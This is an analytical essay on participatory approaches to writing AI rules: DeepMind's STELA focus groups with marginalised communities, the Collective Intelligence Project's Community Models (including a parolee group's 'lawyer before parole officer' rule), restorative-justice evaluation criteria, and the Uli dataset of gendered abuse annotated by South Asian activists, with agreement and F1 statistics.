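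The team then prompted Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, to play both a hostile user and a chatbot that gives in. Many prompts asked for answers that would "subtly imply" a stereotype or cite "statistics that suggest" one. The model produced hundreds of dialogues per prompt, and the team read them until they had at least one suitable example for each theme. They rejected dialogues that were plainly harmless or very toxic, partly to spare the participants, and sometimes edited the rest. Each session covered six to ten dialogues.

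In the first session with each group, the moderator asked what was missing from the themes, and the team used the answers when choosing dialogues for the second session. So participants had some say over the agenda, but only after DeepMind had decided that the subject would be toxic speech.

### From a remark to a rule

Two authors took notes and separately sorted what people said. They wrote provisional rules from complaints about an answer and from suggestions for a better one. For example, a participant's comment that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept a rule even if only one of them had drawn it from a session. Finally, they merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38.

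In one dialogue from the Southeast Asian sessions, a user who mentioned coming from a rural part of the region asked about the cost of a computer science PhD at Berkeley and about a scholarship. The chatbot replied that the user was probably eligible. When the user added that they had worked as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot reversed its answer and said they no longer counted as underprivileged. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it could not "make a determination from [its] vantage point" and sent the user to someone better able to help. The discussion also covered the effect on the user: "You just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat".

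Bergman and colleagues cite the first remark when describing a complaint from several groups that the chatbot assumed too much about its users. The Southeast Asian participants' provisional rule was that the chatbot should not "assume the user's preferences". The Latina/o/x version covered assumptions about "users and their preferences", and the women's version covered "too many assumptions of user or wants of user". The team merged all three into a final rule that the chatbot should not "assume any qualities about the user", such as identity, preferences or intentions, unless the user has stated them.

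The merged rule is clearer than the three it replaced, and it would have prevented the scholarship answer. It is also stricter, since the women's version ruled out only making too many assumptions. But it leaves out why participants objected to that answer. They thought it could discourage someone from applying, and they worried that bad advice does more damage to minorities. The rule applies equally to a guess about eligibility for financial aid and a guess about someone's taste in films.

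What remains is very close to a rule that developers already had for Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind introduced in 2022: "Do not make assumptions about the user; only draw conclusions supported by the dialogue." Three communities arrived at nearly the same rule, which gives some support to Sparrow's. But a reader comparing the two lists could not tell that the participants had contributed anything.

In a dialogue that African American participants discussed, the user asked a chatbot why African Americans are underrepresented in tech. The chatbot blamed the digital divide, saying that they are less likely to have computers and internet access "due to socio-economic factors". A participant called this "partly correct" but said the chatbot had ignored the fact that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools." The participant's explanation is better because it includes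 a cause and the people responsible for it, while the chatbot only attributed one disadvantage to another.

Bergman and colleagues report the remark next to rules that the chatbot should "note when a social and political issue is nuanced" and point to "useful external resources". A chatbot could follow both without mentioning schools. Under another rule, it should give multiple perspectives on social and political issues and note clearly if one side has a much stronger factual basis. A chatbot following that rule might present the claim that Black schools get unequal services as one opinion among several.

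The problem is mostly the format, because a short list of rules for every possible conversation has no place for a fact about schools. This isn't the contributory injustice Dotson described, since nobody in the session refused to understand the participant. Bergman and colleagues suggest putting participants' reasons into the detailed guidelines that annotators use. The remark could then serve as an example of what a good answer includes.

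### Concepts from one community

The team later sorted the rules into ten categories. The rules have 47 category labels if each rule is counted once, and 99 if each is counted once for every community it came from. On average, a rule came from about two of the four communities.

Bergman and colleagues name three rules that were each unique to one group. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants. African American participants did not want it to make "inferences about race based on skin colour". Southeast Asian participants objected to "negative or denigrating language" about the culture or customs of a specific group.

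Only the first rule depends on the history of a particular word, but the experts had already listed "illegals" as a theme before the focus groups met. The rule about customs names no Southeast Asian custom and could have come from almost any minority. None of the three rules gives the chatbot a concept that its developers probably lacked. The rules may still be useful, because developers can know about an objection and ignore it. But the rules are weak evidence that the process can turn a community's own hermeneutical resources into a rule.

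To avoid misreading participants, the researchers kept their quotations and asked four experts, one for each group, to check whether the rules were clear and faithful to the quotations. The experts would catch a rule that contradicted what someone had said, but they are less likely to notice one that matches a participant's words and misses the point. The participant who made the remark is best placed to notice that.

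Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, argue that this kind of translation can itself be an epistemic injustice. When researchers replace participants' vocabulary with their own, they imply that the participants' words were wrong. DeVito, a trans woman, recalls a study of online spaces related to eating disorders. Although the team included other trans people, her co-authors kept leaving out the results about trans women because those results did not form a clear narrative. DeVito and the lead author contrasted them with the results for transmasculine participants, and the contrast became the paper's focus. She also regrets relying on a standard book by an outsider for a study of Hijra people in Bangladesh. She concludes that neither a trans researcher nor one from the same culture could stand in for a Hijra authority.

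By that standard, STELA's experts were not enough. Ajmani and colleagues recommend starting from the community's vocabulary and having participants check the researchers' account (member checking). Kay and colleagues also propose consulting a group twice when testing whether a model repeats prejudiced stories about it. Members first describe the stories and later judge the model's output.

Participants can also write the text themselves. In workshops described in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), small groups stated their own goals by completing a sentence that begins "We want an LLM that lets us". One group wanted to work with vulnerable people "carefully and responsibly". However, these participants were researchers, who write such sentences as part of their job, and the organisers' template still determined what kind of thing they could ask for.

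### How the rules compare with developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with three lists from developers: Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude (which they count as 57 rules), the 23 rules for Sparrow, and the 11 for Meta's Llama 2. Two authors assigned each rule to one or more of the ten categories and resolved their disagreements through discussion. The table shows the percentage of each list's labels that fall in each category.

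| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Helpful | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Considerate | 12.8 | 15.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Humble | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Harmless | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Honest | 10.6 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Factual | 10.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Formal | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Rights-respecting | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
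| Deferential | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

STELA's percentages come from only ten labels for impartiality and five for harmlessness, so a few different labelling decisions would change them substantially. Counting rules instead of labels still shows the same pattern. About a quarter of STELA's rules concern impartiality and about an eighth concern harmlessness, while all 11 of Llama 2's rules concern harmlessness. Differences between the communities are less certain. Bergman and colleagues write that the Latina/o/x groups prioritised impartiality, but the groups' rules have five labels for impartiality and five for helpfulness.

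Impartiality here mainly meant that a chatbot should not favour one group of people or treat one culture as the norm. A Latina/o/x participant complained that chatbots dwell on the bad side of only some cultures. The participant said it would be very strange for a chatbot to answer a general question about the United States by bringing up its reputation for gun violence.

Bergman and colleagues draw on epistemic injustice to suggest why participants cared so much about this. People whose experiences others routinely play down or ignore may be especially anxious that AI should not do the same. This is plausible, but the choice of dialogues may be a simpler explanation. The researchers had prompted the model for veiled stereotypes and slanted statistics, then thrown out the most toxic results. People who read several examples of subtle bias will complain about bias, and they have little reason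 to ask that a chatbot not threaten anyone. The team could have separated the two explanations by showing the same dialogues to people outside the four groups.

Anthropic has also since replaced its 2023 list with a new constitution, and says its approach has "evolved significantly". Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 the company was training Claude to be even-handed on political questions and testing for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on the company's test and Llama 4 scored 66%. But a model that is neutral between political views, and describes both parties' immigration policies fairly, could still treat American culture as normal and Vietnamese culture as exotic.

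### No rules on rights or long-term risk

None of STELA's rules fell into the categories for human rights or deference, while Anthropic's list has nine labels in each. Deference covers rules about putting humanity's interests above the AI's own and not seeking power. Anthropic's list is also the only one that mentions existential risk.

Part of the gap in rights comes from how the rules were sorted into categories. One of STELA's rules is that the chatbot should show no prejudice against or preference for people because of their race, ethnicity, culture or religion. Bergman and colleagues give this rule as an example of impartiality, but their definition of rights-respecting rules includes freedom from discrimination, which they also mention among the rights in the Claude and Llama 2 lists. The same concern could therefore raise STELA's score for impartiality and the developers' score for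 rights. Something similar may have happened to the remark about Black schools, which Bergman and colleagues discuss as a point about helpfulness, although Anthropic's list mentions a right to education.

Sorting cannot explain why topics such as privacy, freedom of thought and political participation appear in the developers' lists but, as Bergman and colleagues report, did not come up in their sessions at all. The developers had found these topics in a different way. VentureBeat quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the company chose principles like those in the UN Declaration of Human Rights, which "enjoy broad agreement and were created in a participatory way". Someone adapting the Declaration starts with a list of rights, whereas a participant in STELA started with a chatbot's answer about a scholarship or the wage gap, and the researchers wrote a rule only if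 the participant found fault with the answer or suggested a better one.

That procedure gave people almost no occasion to talk about an AI that seeks power. They could have raised it when asked about missing themes, but that question referred to the themes in the dialogues, which were kinds of toxic speech. The timing may also have mattered, because the sessions took place in the first months after ChatGPT's release, before extinction risk from AI became a common news topic.

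So the gap is poor evidence that the participants did not value human rights or worry about the long term, and no evidence that they did. Researchers would have to ask them directly, but people may endorse a principle partly because it is put in front of them. The public in Anthropic's vote endorsed a principle on human rights that the researchers had shown them.

In a second external review at the end of the study, experts checked the whole ruleset against human rights principles, legal standards and good practice in trust and safety, the industry's term for protecting users from abuse. Bergman and colleagues kept this feedback out of the published rules because the review was not meant to defer to participants. In their discussion, they say the review revealed some tensions between community rules and human rights or legal considerations, but they do not name the rules involved. They conclude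 that deferring to experts in such cases "may be a necessary corrective".

This makes it unclear who would be the author of the rules a company used. The published list contains the participants' preferences as the researchers understood them, but any company would probably apply the corrective before using it. Without knowing which rules the reviewers objected to, an outsider cannot tell whether they found a real danger to someone's rights or only a legal risk for the company.

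### What happened to the rules

The study ended with the list of rules. Bergman and colleagues report no model trained on it, and no published account of one seems to have appeared since. They say it "remains to be seen" whether rules with community input reduce harm better than developers' rules do. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) found that stopping at this stage is common among projects that turn public input into rules or policies, and that many gave no explicit guidance on how to use the result.

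Training a model on the rules would not have been straightforward, because a person or a model would have had to decide which social issues are "nuanced" and when one side has "a much stronger factual basis". Bergman and colleagues point out that annotators will read a rule in the light of their own background. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that different models also interpret the same principle differently when they have no interpretive guidance. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) adds that these interpretive choices become visible only in what the model writes. The participants' reasons for the rules would have been the best guide to what they meant.

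Peter and Devlin object that the rules aren't written for any particular use. Their example is the rule that a chatbot "should not pretend to know the user personally", which is sensible for a chatbot that gives financial advice but would spoil a video game in which a character is the player's old friend. They also criticise the researchers for reducing everyone's input to a single set of general principles, but credit STELA with giving participants room for debate and paying them well.

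*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the nearest thing STELA has to a successor. It criticises STELA for having researchers choose the dialogues and themes, and tests a different method with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and professionals from India. Participants were told only the model's intended use, as an educational assistant for history, and talked to it about whatever they liked. The Indian group asked about colonial rule and Kashmir, among other things. Participants then used their own words to label the values they saw in the answers, grouped the labels, and discussed which mattered most.

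The results are a reason for caution about merging rules. Both groups used the label "bias", but the Indian professionals mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group meant racial and cultural framing. Combining the labels, as STELA combined similar rules, would have hidden this difference. Soni and colleagues recommend that participants define each label and attach examples to it.

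In CALMA, Soni and colleagues did not recruit participants to represent marginalised groups or train a model on the results. The researchers also still influenced the process. Participants at first labelled the model's answers with words like "summary" and "introduction", and began to name values only after the researchers revised the participants' training.

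## Community Models: constitutions written by three small communities

STELA's participants never saw a chatbot that followed their rules. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which had run the public vote with Anthropic, wanted to give small groups a chatbot that did. In an update from the third quarter of 2024, CIP introduced Community Models for groups that had "clear use cases" and needed cheaper ways to shape AI together. CIP's *2024 Annual Report* named six partners, including a project for people leaving prison, and described a platform that would include fine-tuning. When CIP reported what it had learned on 18 November 2025, the framework shaped a model only while it was answering, not through fine-tuning.

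### From a vote to an answer

Members write principles on Polis and vote on each other's. As in the experiment with Anthropic, the software keeps only principles with high support in every opinion group. Each person's vote counts for much more in a small community. If twelve people split into opinion groups of eight and four, each member of the smaller group has a quarter of its votes.

The finished constitution then guides an existing model, which goes through four steps for every question:

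1. It analyses the question against the constitution.
2. It drafts an answer.
3. It evaluates the draft against the principles.
4. It refines the draft, and the user sees the result.

Community Models gives the model the constitution with each question, without changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Anthropic's trained model did not need the constitution each time. With Community Models, a community can change a principle and see the effect in the next answer. The model can also use every principle for each answer, instead of one drawn at random.

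The model has only the concepts it learned in training, plus whatever the constitution explains. If it misreads a principle that asks for "trauma-informed" answers, it will probably approve its own mistaken draft, because the same model writes the draft and checks it.

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar procedure. The model scores its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle and revises it if any score falls below 3. Answers conformed better to the principles, even to ones quite unlike those the developers had emphasised in training. Serious violations, already rare, became rarer. The researchers attribute these improvements to models finding it easier to recognise a violation in a finished text than to avoid one while writing.

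CIP's method therefore probably changes answers too, though not necessarily in the way a community would want. CIP has itself warned about automated checks. Its review of the year, *Democracy and AI* (2025), lists its finding that language models used as judges are "individually fragile and prone to biased outputs".

### What the communities asked for

One of the three communities in CIP's report was a group of Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy. They wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English that could explain what AI policy would mean for different parts of Sri Lankan society. Their constitution emphasised literacy about local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and local examples to explain difficult technical ideas.

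A principle requiring good Sinhala will not improve a model's Sinhala, and a principle about Sri Lankan law helps only if the model has learned the law or someone gives it the text. CIP met the same problem before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, when it and local civil society groups tested models on practical civic questions. It reports that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included the local context.

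The second community was a network of Nigerian influencers who wanted help with ethical questions about data privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. Their large audiences give them a voice at home, though American developers may hear little from them. They asked for a model that would flag ethical red lines, respect Nigeria's varied cultural and religious norms, and recommend local, community-driven solutions before outside intervention. The first two requests would suit almost any constitution. The third is more useful because it sets an order that a reader can check an answer against.

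CIP does not say how many people took part in any of the groups, and its report summarises the constitutions instead of printing them. CIP's *Community Model Library*, where visitors can chat with the models, gives each community's description and a version number. In November 2026, it listed version 2 of the journalists' and influencers' models and version 3 of the model for people leaving prison. All three had evidently been revised, but a model inspired by quotations from the film director David Lynch had reached version 5, so the version numbers are weak evidence of how much a community deliberated. Only three of the six partners named in 2024 appear in the library.

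### Lawyers before parole officers

The third community, the Second Life Project, grew out of a weekly game of Dungeons & Dragons in San Francisco. Its founder had met formerly incarcerated people at a public lecture. The game had been their main escape in prison, but they had nowhere to play after their release. MIT Solve's *The Second Life Project*, a prize application from around 2020, describes a community of about 150 people with shared houses that the residents run themselves. About 50 members had been in prison, and almost all of them were still on parole.

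Isolation is a common problem after a long prison sentence. The Sentencing Project's *Learning life all over again* (2026), based on interviews with 33 people released after long-term imprisonment, attributes some of their difficulties to their many years cut off from family and community.

Another version of the *Community Model Library* includes a statement of why Second Life wanted a chatbot. The members' therapists work for the parole department and may pass on anything they hear to a parole agent. Members also wanted to ask about pronouns and gender without offending anybody, since ideas about both had changed while they were in prison. And they wanted advice that took account of "post incarceration syndrome", extreme isolation and "skin hunger" (a lack of touch). The statement mostly refers to the members as "they", so someone may have written it on their behalf.

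The community tried two prompts on Claude and ChatGPT. In one, a person on life parole in San Francisco has "been given a DUI" (a charge of driving under the influence) and asks what to do. Both chatbots gave what the statement calls "boiler plate" answers, similar to the parole department's. The statement ends with an instruction to always recommend contacting a lawyer before the parole officer, and CIP reports that the constitution gave legal counsel the same priority.

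The order matters because a lawyer must normally keep a client's account confidential, while a parole officer can use it as a reason to send the person back to prison. The founder describes a member who returned to prison for parole violations after serving 22 years and spending one year free. Being open with a therapist is sensible advice for most people, but it is dangerous for someone in this position. The rule also needs care, because parole conditions often require people to report an arrest promptly. A model that interpreted "lawyer first" as "say nothing" could get someone into worse trouble.

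This rule uses only concepts that everyone involved already understands and the model can already use: "therapist", "lawyer", "confidential" and "parole officer". The members knew how these roles worked where they lived and what to do about it.

"Post-incarceration syndrome" is closer to a neglected concept. The community didn't coin the term; *Five Best Practices for Trauma Informed Reentry* (2025) credits researchers with the theory that trauma in prison can lead to such a syndrome, which resembles post-traumatic stress disorder. The members found the term useful, but the chatbots' stock answers apparently didn't reflect it. This is weaker than contributory injustice in Dotson's sense, because CIP doesn't indicate that a developer had considered the term and refused to use it.

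Parolees could also face testimonial injustice. If they complained that they could not speak freely in therapy, officials might believe them less out of prejudice and dismiss the complaint as a criminal's evasiveness. Neither CIP nor the founder describes such an exchange.

The distinction affects what a constitution can do. Local knowledge may need only one clear sentence, and the four-step method suits it well because the model already has every concept in that sentence. A new or neglected concept would also need a careful explanation, so the method could fail there even if the parole rule works perfectly. Local knowledge also applies only in certain places. The parole rule would be useless in Portland, Maine, where Second Life was planning a house, because according to the founder there is no parole there.

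CIP says "outside expert panels were unlikely to find" the rule, but that depends on the panel. AI researchers and clinicians might well miss it, while a parole attorney would probably think of it at once. The constitutional process recorded what the community already knew, since the founder had raised the underlying problem years earlier in the prize application, which says that all the members' therapists had required some waiver of confidentiality.

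The founder had also proposed a different remedy, employing people with both legal and therapeutic training so that attorney-client privilege would protect what members told them from being reported. A constitution can make a chatbot warn people about reporting, but it cannot make the chat confidential, and a parolee who types out the details of a drink-driving arrest leaves a written record.

### Why the members did not use their models

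All three communities finished their constitutions and deployed a model, but the Collective Intelligence Project found that the people who took part often made little use of it afterwards. It gives no usage figures and does not compare the models' answers with an ordinary chatbot's, though it suggests that others make side-by-side comparisons. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether members neglected a better tool or one much like what they already had.

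One of CIP's explanations is that people tend to start with abstract values. They readily agree that an AI should be fair, but find it much harder to say what fair behaviour would look like or where current models fall short. The tool may have encouraged this by asking for principles. Few people would vote against CIP's example, "The AI should understand and respect local cultural norms". CIP now advises communities to start from prompts that ChatGPT consistently gets wrong, as Second Life had already done with its two test prompts. If Second Life's members also lost interest, abstraction cannot be the whole explanation, but CIP doesn't report use separately for each community.

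CIP also found that most people use AI alone, which leads to a more serious objection. A general model adapts to its user, so a parolee can tell it in two sentences what the constitution says about therapists and parole officers, and may get much the same answer. As general models get better at following such instructions, a community's own model adds less. In its 2024 report, CIP placed community input midway between personalisation and "regression to the mean". A year later, it acknowledged that for personal tasks people could "prompt their way" to what they needed.

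This objection assumes that users know what to type. The people who wrote Second Life's constitution already knew that a therapist can report to a parole agent, so they had the least need of a model to warn them. Somebody released last week may not know this, and so would not mention it in a prompt. A rule written by others could help that person more than any amount of personalisation. Low use by the people who wrote a constitution is therefore a poor measure of its value, and CIP reports nothing about newcomers. It did conclude that such projects should solve distribution first, and the people most likely to benefit are probably the hardest to reach.

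In the Sri Lankan election test, models often failed even when given the local context, which is another reason to doubt that prompting is enough. This result also counts against Community Models, because a constitution that a model reads while answering is a kind of prompt.

CIP now thinks that collective rules matter most where an institution controls the system, such as a school district's AI tutor, a hospital's triage software or a state court's legal tools. A pupil cannot use a prompt to override the district's settings. The argument is sensible, but CIP only suggests these as places to try the framework and reports no trial in any of them. Holstein and Zhu (2025) describe a related case from Dutch Wikipedia, whose editors worked out what they meant by article quality while helping to develop a model to assess it. A private prompt would not have helped them much, because they all edit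 the same encyclopedia. They also already had considerable control over the encyclopedia.

People on parole have no such control over a parole department. If the department ran a chatbot, it would have good reason to reject a rule that sends people to a lawyer first. If its officers joined the vote and formed their own opinion group, group-aware consensus would let them block the rule. When an institution runs the chatbot, the rules therefore depend heavily on who counts as a member of the community, and the institution will often decide that.

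### Communities that write the test

Wang, Epps and colleagues, in *AI for Abolition?* (2025), started from people's work and asked what they would want AI to do. They collaborated with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who bring together people who have caused harm and people who have suffered it, to seek repair instead of punishment. Transformative justice also tries to address the wider conditions behind the harm. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners, then held a "dreaming session" in which six of them checked the findings, heard a short introduction to AI, and imagined technology that could help them mediate fictional conflicts.

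Much of what they wanted was mundane, such as agendas, email templates and statistics for funders. None of the seven uses the researchers identified would have the AI deal directly with the people in a conflict. CIP says people often reach concrete needs like these only after stating abstract values.

Wang and colleagues derived six principles from the interviews and turned them into twelve criteria for judging a model's answers. They call the resulting values a "constitution", but people, rather than the model, would apply it. Their plan, published before they had any results, was to give each prompt ten times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Change Agent. Annotators would then choose between pairs of answers, rate each answer on every value, and highlight the words that justified the rating.

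The criteria show how a concept can lose part of its meaning when researchers make it measurable. One principle begins "We need each other to be response-able and accountable", where "response-able" plays on responsibility and the ability to respond. The corresponding criterion tests whether an answer assumes that people have agency and "can take personal accountability for their actions". It omits the coined word and the idea that people need each other to be accountable, although a separate criterion rewards encouraging practitioners to lean on their community.

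Another criterion favours answers without words such as "punishment", "shame" and "need to/should". A model could avoid these words and still recommend something punitive. It might also lose marks for telling a parolee "you should call a lawyer first", even though Second Life wanted that advice.

CIP has also moved towards evaluation. Its *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that communities have a great deal of tacit knowledge about where AI succeeds and fails, and need tools to write their own tests. A domestic violence support network in Mexico, for instance, needs to know whether a model can sustain trauma-informed counselling in Spanish. CIP built Weval, a platform for such tests. In 2025, it also launched Samiksha in India with Microsoft Research and Karya, which pays workers across the country to write and evaluate queries. By the end of that year, Samiksha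 had more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual evaluations. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in healthcare, where community feedback influences what the test covers, how the researchers build it and how they score the answers.

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) argues that evaluations are a promising outlet for public feedback because they can influence consequential decisions. They also avoid the problem of low use that a new chatbot faces, since a test can lead to changes in a model people already use. But the developer still decides whether to act on a bad score.

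In October 2026, CIP published lessons from a free-expression evaluation built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India. That month it also published a guest essay about a benchmark on Women, Peace and Security, a United Nations agenda on women's role in preventing and resolving conflict. According to the essay's title, models have learned what the agenda is but "Just Don't Bring It Up Unprompted". If so, the concept is already in the weights, and giving a model a single principle to read before it answers might be enough to make it mention the agenda.

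## The Uli dataset: South Asian activists define gendered abuse for a classifier

A one-line principle can guide a model only if the model has already learned the concept it refers to. The makers of Uli, a browser plugin that hides abusive posts from the people they target, had no such model. When they began in June 2021, they could not find even a basic list of slurs in Hindi, Tamil or Indian English. So they asked activists to label thousands of tweets for training a classifier to recognize gendered abuse.

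Uli ("chisel" in Tamil) is a joint project of Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group of technologists, researchers and artists, and the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bengaluru. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two organisations produced the data.

### What the activists wanted

Between July and October 2021, the team held interviews and focus groups over Zoom with more than thirty activists and researchers who work on gender and minority rights in South Asia. The team's newsletter, Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2021), puts the number at more than 50, perhaps because it covers a longer period. Fatigue was the most common reaction to abuse, and humour was the most common way of answering it, which the team took as a warning about what the tool should leave alone.

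Participants stressed context: who made a statement, whom it addressed and what was happening in the world at the time. They also wanted Uli to catch abuse that platforms' rules permit. They did not worry much about hiding too many posts, because the plugin hides a post only from the person who installed it. This gave the team a reason to define abuse more broadly than most datasets do, though it applies only while the user controls the filter.

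The activists had less influence over whether to build a classifier. *…the tool is under development…* (2023), by team member Cheshta Arora, describes a failed workshop that ended half an hour early after long silences. Participants doubted that machine learning could distinguish an abusive use of a slur from a casual or reclaimed one. In a separate conversation, a feminist who builds technology said that with limited resources she would keep the filtering simple and add tools for archiving evidence. Someone on the team replied that machine learning was a high priority, partly because the team had promised it to its funders.

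### Splitting the question

The team collected about 1.3 million tweets from 2018 to 2021 by searching for slurs that activists had supplied, tweets by known abusers and replies to prominent women. It treated Indian English as a separate language because some of the activists had suggested it. Most of the tweets were harmless, so the team scored them with existing toxicity classifiers and sampled from the whole range of scores, aiming for about 8,000 posts per language. The sample therefore included posts that the classifiers had rated as harmless, so annotators could find abuse that the classifiers had missed.

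Four team members of marginalised genders drafted the annotation guideline over three months. They labelled small batches of posts, at first with detailed categories such as body shaming, sarcasm and threats. They then cut these down to two questions, whether a post was gendered abuse and whether it contained explicit or aggressive language, because the annotators would be activists with other work to do. The team opened the task to outsiders once its own agreement score on these questions exceeded 0.3, which is low by the usual standards.

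New annotators worked in pairs. Each pair labelled a hundred posts and discussed their disagreements, and repeated this exercise two or three times. Some disagreements came from misreading the guideline. Others arose because the team had replaced every user's handle with a placeholder, and each annotator silently imagined a different person receiving the post. According to Arora and colleagues, the team therefore split the first question, which left three:

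1. Is the post gendered abuse when it is *not* directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
2. Is it gendered abuse when it *is* directed at such a person?
3. Is it explicit or aggressive?

Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2022) quotes a reply that shows what this changed: "Ur own quom is not afraid of you … look what is happening in Afghanistan". "Quom" is apparently *qaum*, a Hindi and Urdu word for a people or religious community. An annotator who pictures two men arguing about politics will find nothing gendered in the reply. Another, who pictures it sent to a Muslim woman journalist, will recognise a common way of using a woman's religion to drive her out of a conversation and call it gendered abuse. Under the single question, the two would have given opposite answers without either being wrong. Both can answer "no" to the first of the split questions and "yes" to the second.

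The split allowed the guideline to include the annotators' own concept of gendered abuse. They considered any hate speech against a person of marginalised gender to be gendered abuse, even when none of the words refer to gender. A caste insult against a Dalit woman (Dalits are people the caste system treats as "untouchable") therefore counts. None of the three rules that the STELA researchers described as unique to one community changed the categories in this way.

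The concept arguably makes "gendered" almost redundant, since Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the second question could cover all forms of abuse. This hardly matters to someone who wants less abuse in her own feed, but a researcher who used the labels to count misogynistic posts would overcount them. The first question is also broad. The team's example of a post that fits it is a complaint about false cases under section 498A, India's criminal provision on cruelty to wives. Many activists see such posts as a familiar attack on abused women, but a platform that removed the posts for everybody would also remove criticism of a law.

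### Who made the change, and how to read it

The team's accounts of the split do not quite match. The January 2022 newsletter already contains a separate question about directed posts, yet it refers to the annotators' work in the future tense. Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) says the team added the question about *undirected* posts because some tweets insulted a man in terms that demean women's bodies. The team may have introduced the directed question early and restricted the other one later because the paired annotators disagreed. If so, the activists' contribution was a refinement, and a smaller one than the paper implies.

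Tattle had promised the expert annotators "the final word" on what counted as abuse, but the team sometimes overruled them. Cheshta Arora recalls that the team let annotators mark "you are cute" as creepy when it was directed at someone, but not "good morning". The team had a reason, since hardly anyone would want a filter that hides every greeting. But a stranger who sends "good morning" every day for a month is harassing someone, and a classifier that reads one post at a time cannot detect this.

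The paper's definitions of the first two questions appear to be swapped. The definition for the question about undirected posts covers posts that become abuse only if they are directed at gender or sexual minorities, while the one for directed posts covers openly misogynistic, sexist and transphobic comments. The paper's preceding paragraph and the January newsletter have the definitions the other way round, as the wording of the questions suggests.

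The annotators' answers support this reading. If the directed question is the broader one, people should often answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, and rarely the reverse. In English and Hindi together, annotators gave the expected combination 4,521 times and the reverse 673 times. One Hindi annotator gave 412 of the 673 and may have understood the questions differently.

### Annotators as co-authors

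Twenty annotators began the project and sixteen stayed to the end, six for Hindi and five each for English and Tamil. Other accounts give a total of 18 or 19, and people joined and left along the way. Most were active in research or campaigns on gender and sexuality in India. At least a third identified as Muslim or as belonging to an oppressed caste. Most lived in large cities. A workshop participant had noticed a similar limit in the choice of platform, saying that only "an urban, English-speaking elite" uses Twitter.

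The annotators labelled posts between March and July 2022 for a fee based on the number of posts. They could skip any question and leave at any time. The team expected them to label 40 posts an hour, which left a minute and a half to read each post and make three judgements about it. The work required people who had suffered abuse to read much more of it, and one annotator congratulated the team on having built "a perfect torture machine".

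All the annotators except one, who asked to remain anonymous, are co-authors of the paper. This is unusual, because dataset papers normally describe annotators as a workforce and give their number. In Fricker's terms, authorship acknowledges them as knowers, and it lets readers see whose judgements the labels record. Authorship alone doesn't show that the annotators had a say in the guideline, the model or the conclusions.

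The preprint lists 25 authors, but the conference's citation record for the published version, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2024), lists only the first ten. The record omits Dharini Priscilla, who annotated the Tamil posts, and Tarunima Prabhakar. Prabhakar leads the research at Tattle, so the list was probably cut short by accident. Still, anyone who copies the record will fail to credit most of the contributors.

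### What the scores mean

The finished dataset has 7,638 posts in English, 7,714 in Hindi and 7,914 in Tamil. In 6,058 of them, or 26%, at least one annotator gave different answers to the first two questions. The share was 18% in English, 20% in Tamil and 40% in Hindi. These were mostly cases where one person thought the answer depended on the target, not disagreements between people, because about four-fifths of the posts had only one annotator. With a single question, that person would have had to guess at a target, and users of the data could not have known which target they had guessed.

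To measure disagreement between people, Arora and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between annotators, and Dₑ is the disagreement chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose half of all answers are "yes", so that two people answering at random would disagree on half the posts. The lowest alpha in the dataset, 0.258, would then mean that two annotators disagree on about 37% of posts, and the highest, 0.721, that they disagree on about 14%. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

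Arora and colleagues then trained two existing language models on the labels. IndicBERT had already been trained on text in Indian languages, and XLM-T on tweets in many languages. The researchers report each model's macro F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers and has a maximum of 1. The F1 score for "yes" combines the share of the model's "yes" predictions that were right with the share of true "yes" cases that it identified. The score for "no" is calculated the same way.

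| Language and question | Alpha | IndicBERT (F1) | XLM-T (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, not directed | 0.402 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| English, directed | 0.258 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| English, explicit | 0.350 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Hindi, not directed | 0.396 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Hindi, directed | 0.314 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Hindi, explicit | 0.501 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Tamil, not directed | 0.488 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Tamil, directed | 0.411 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
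| Tamil, explicit | 0.721 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

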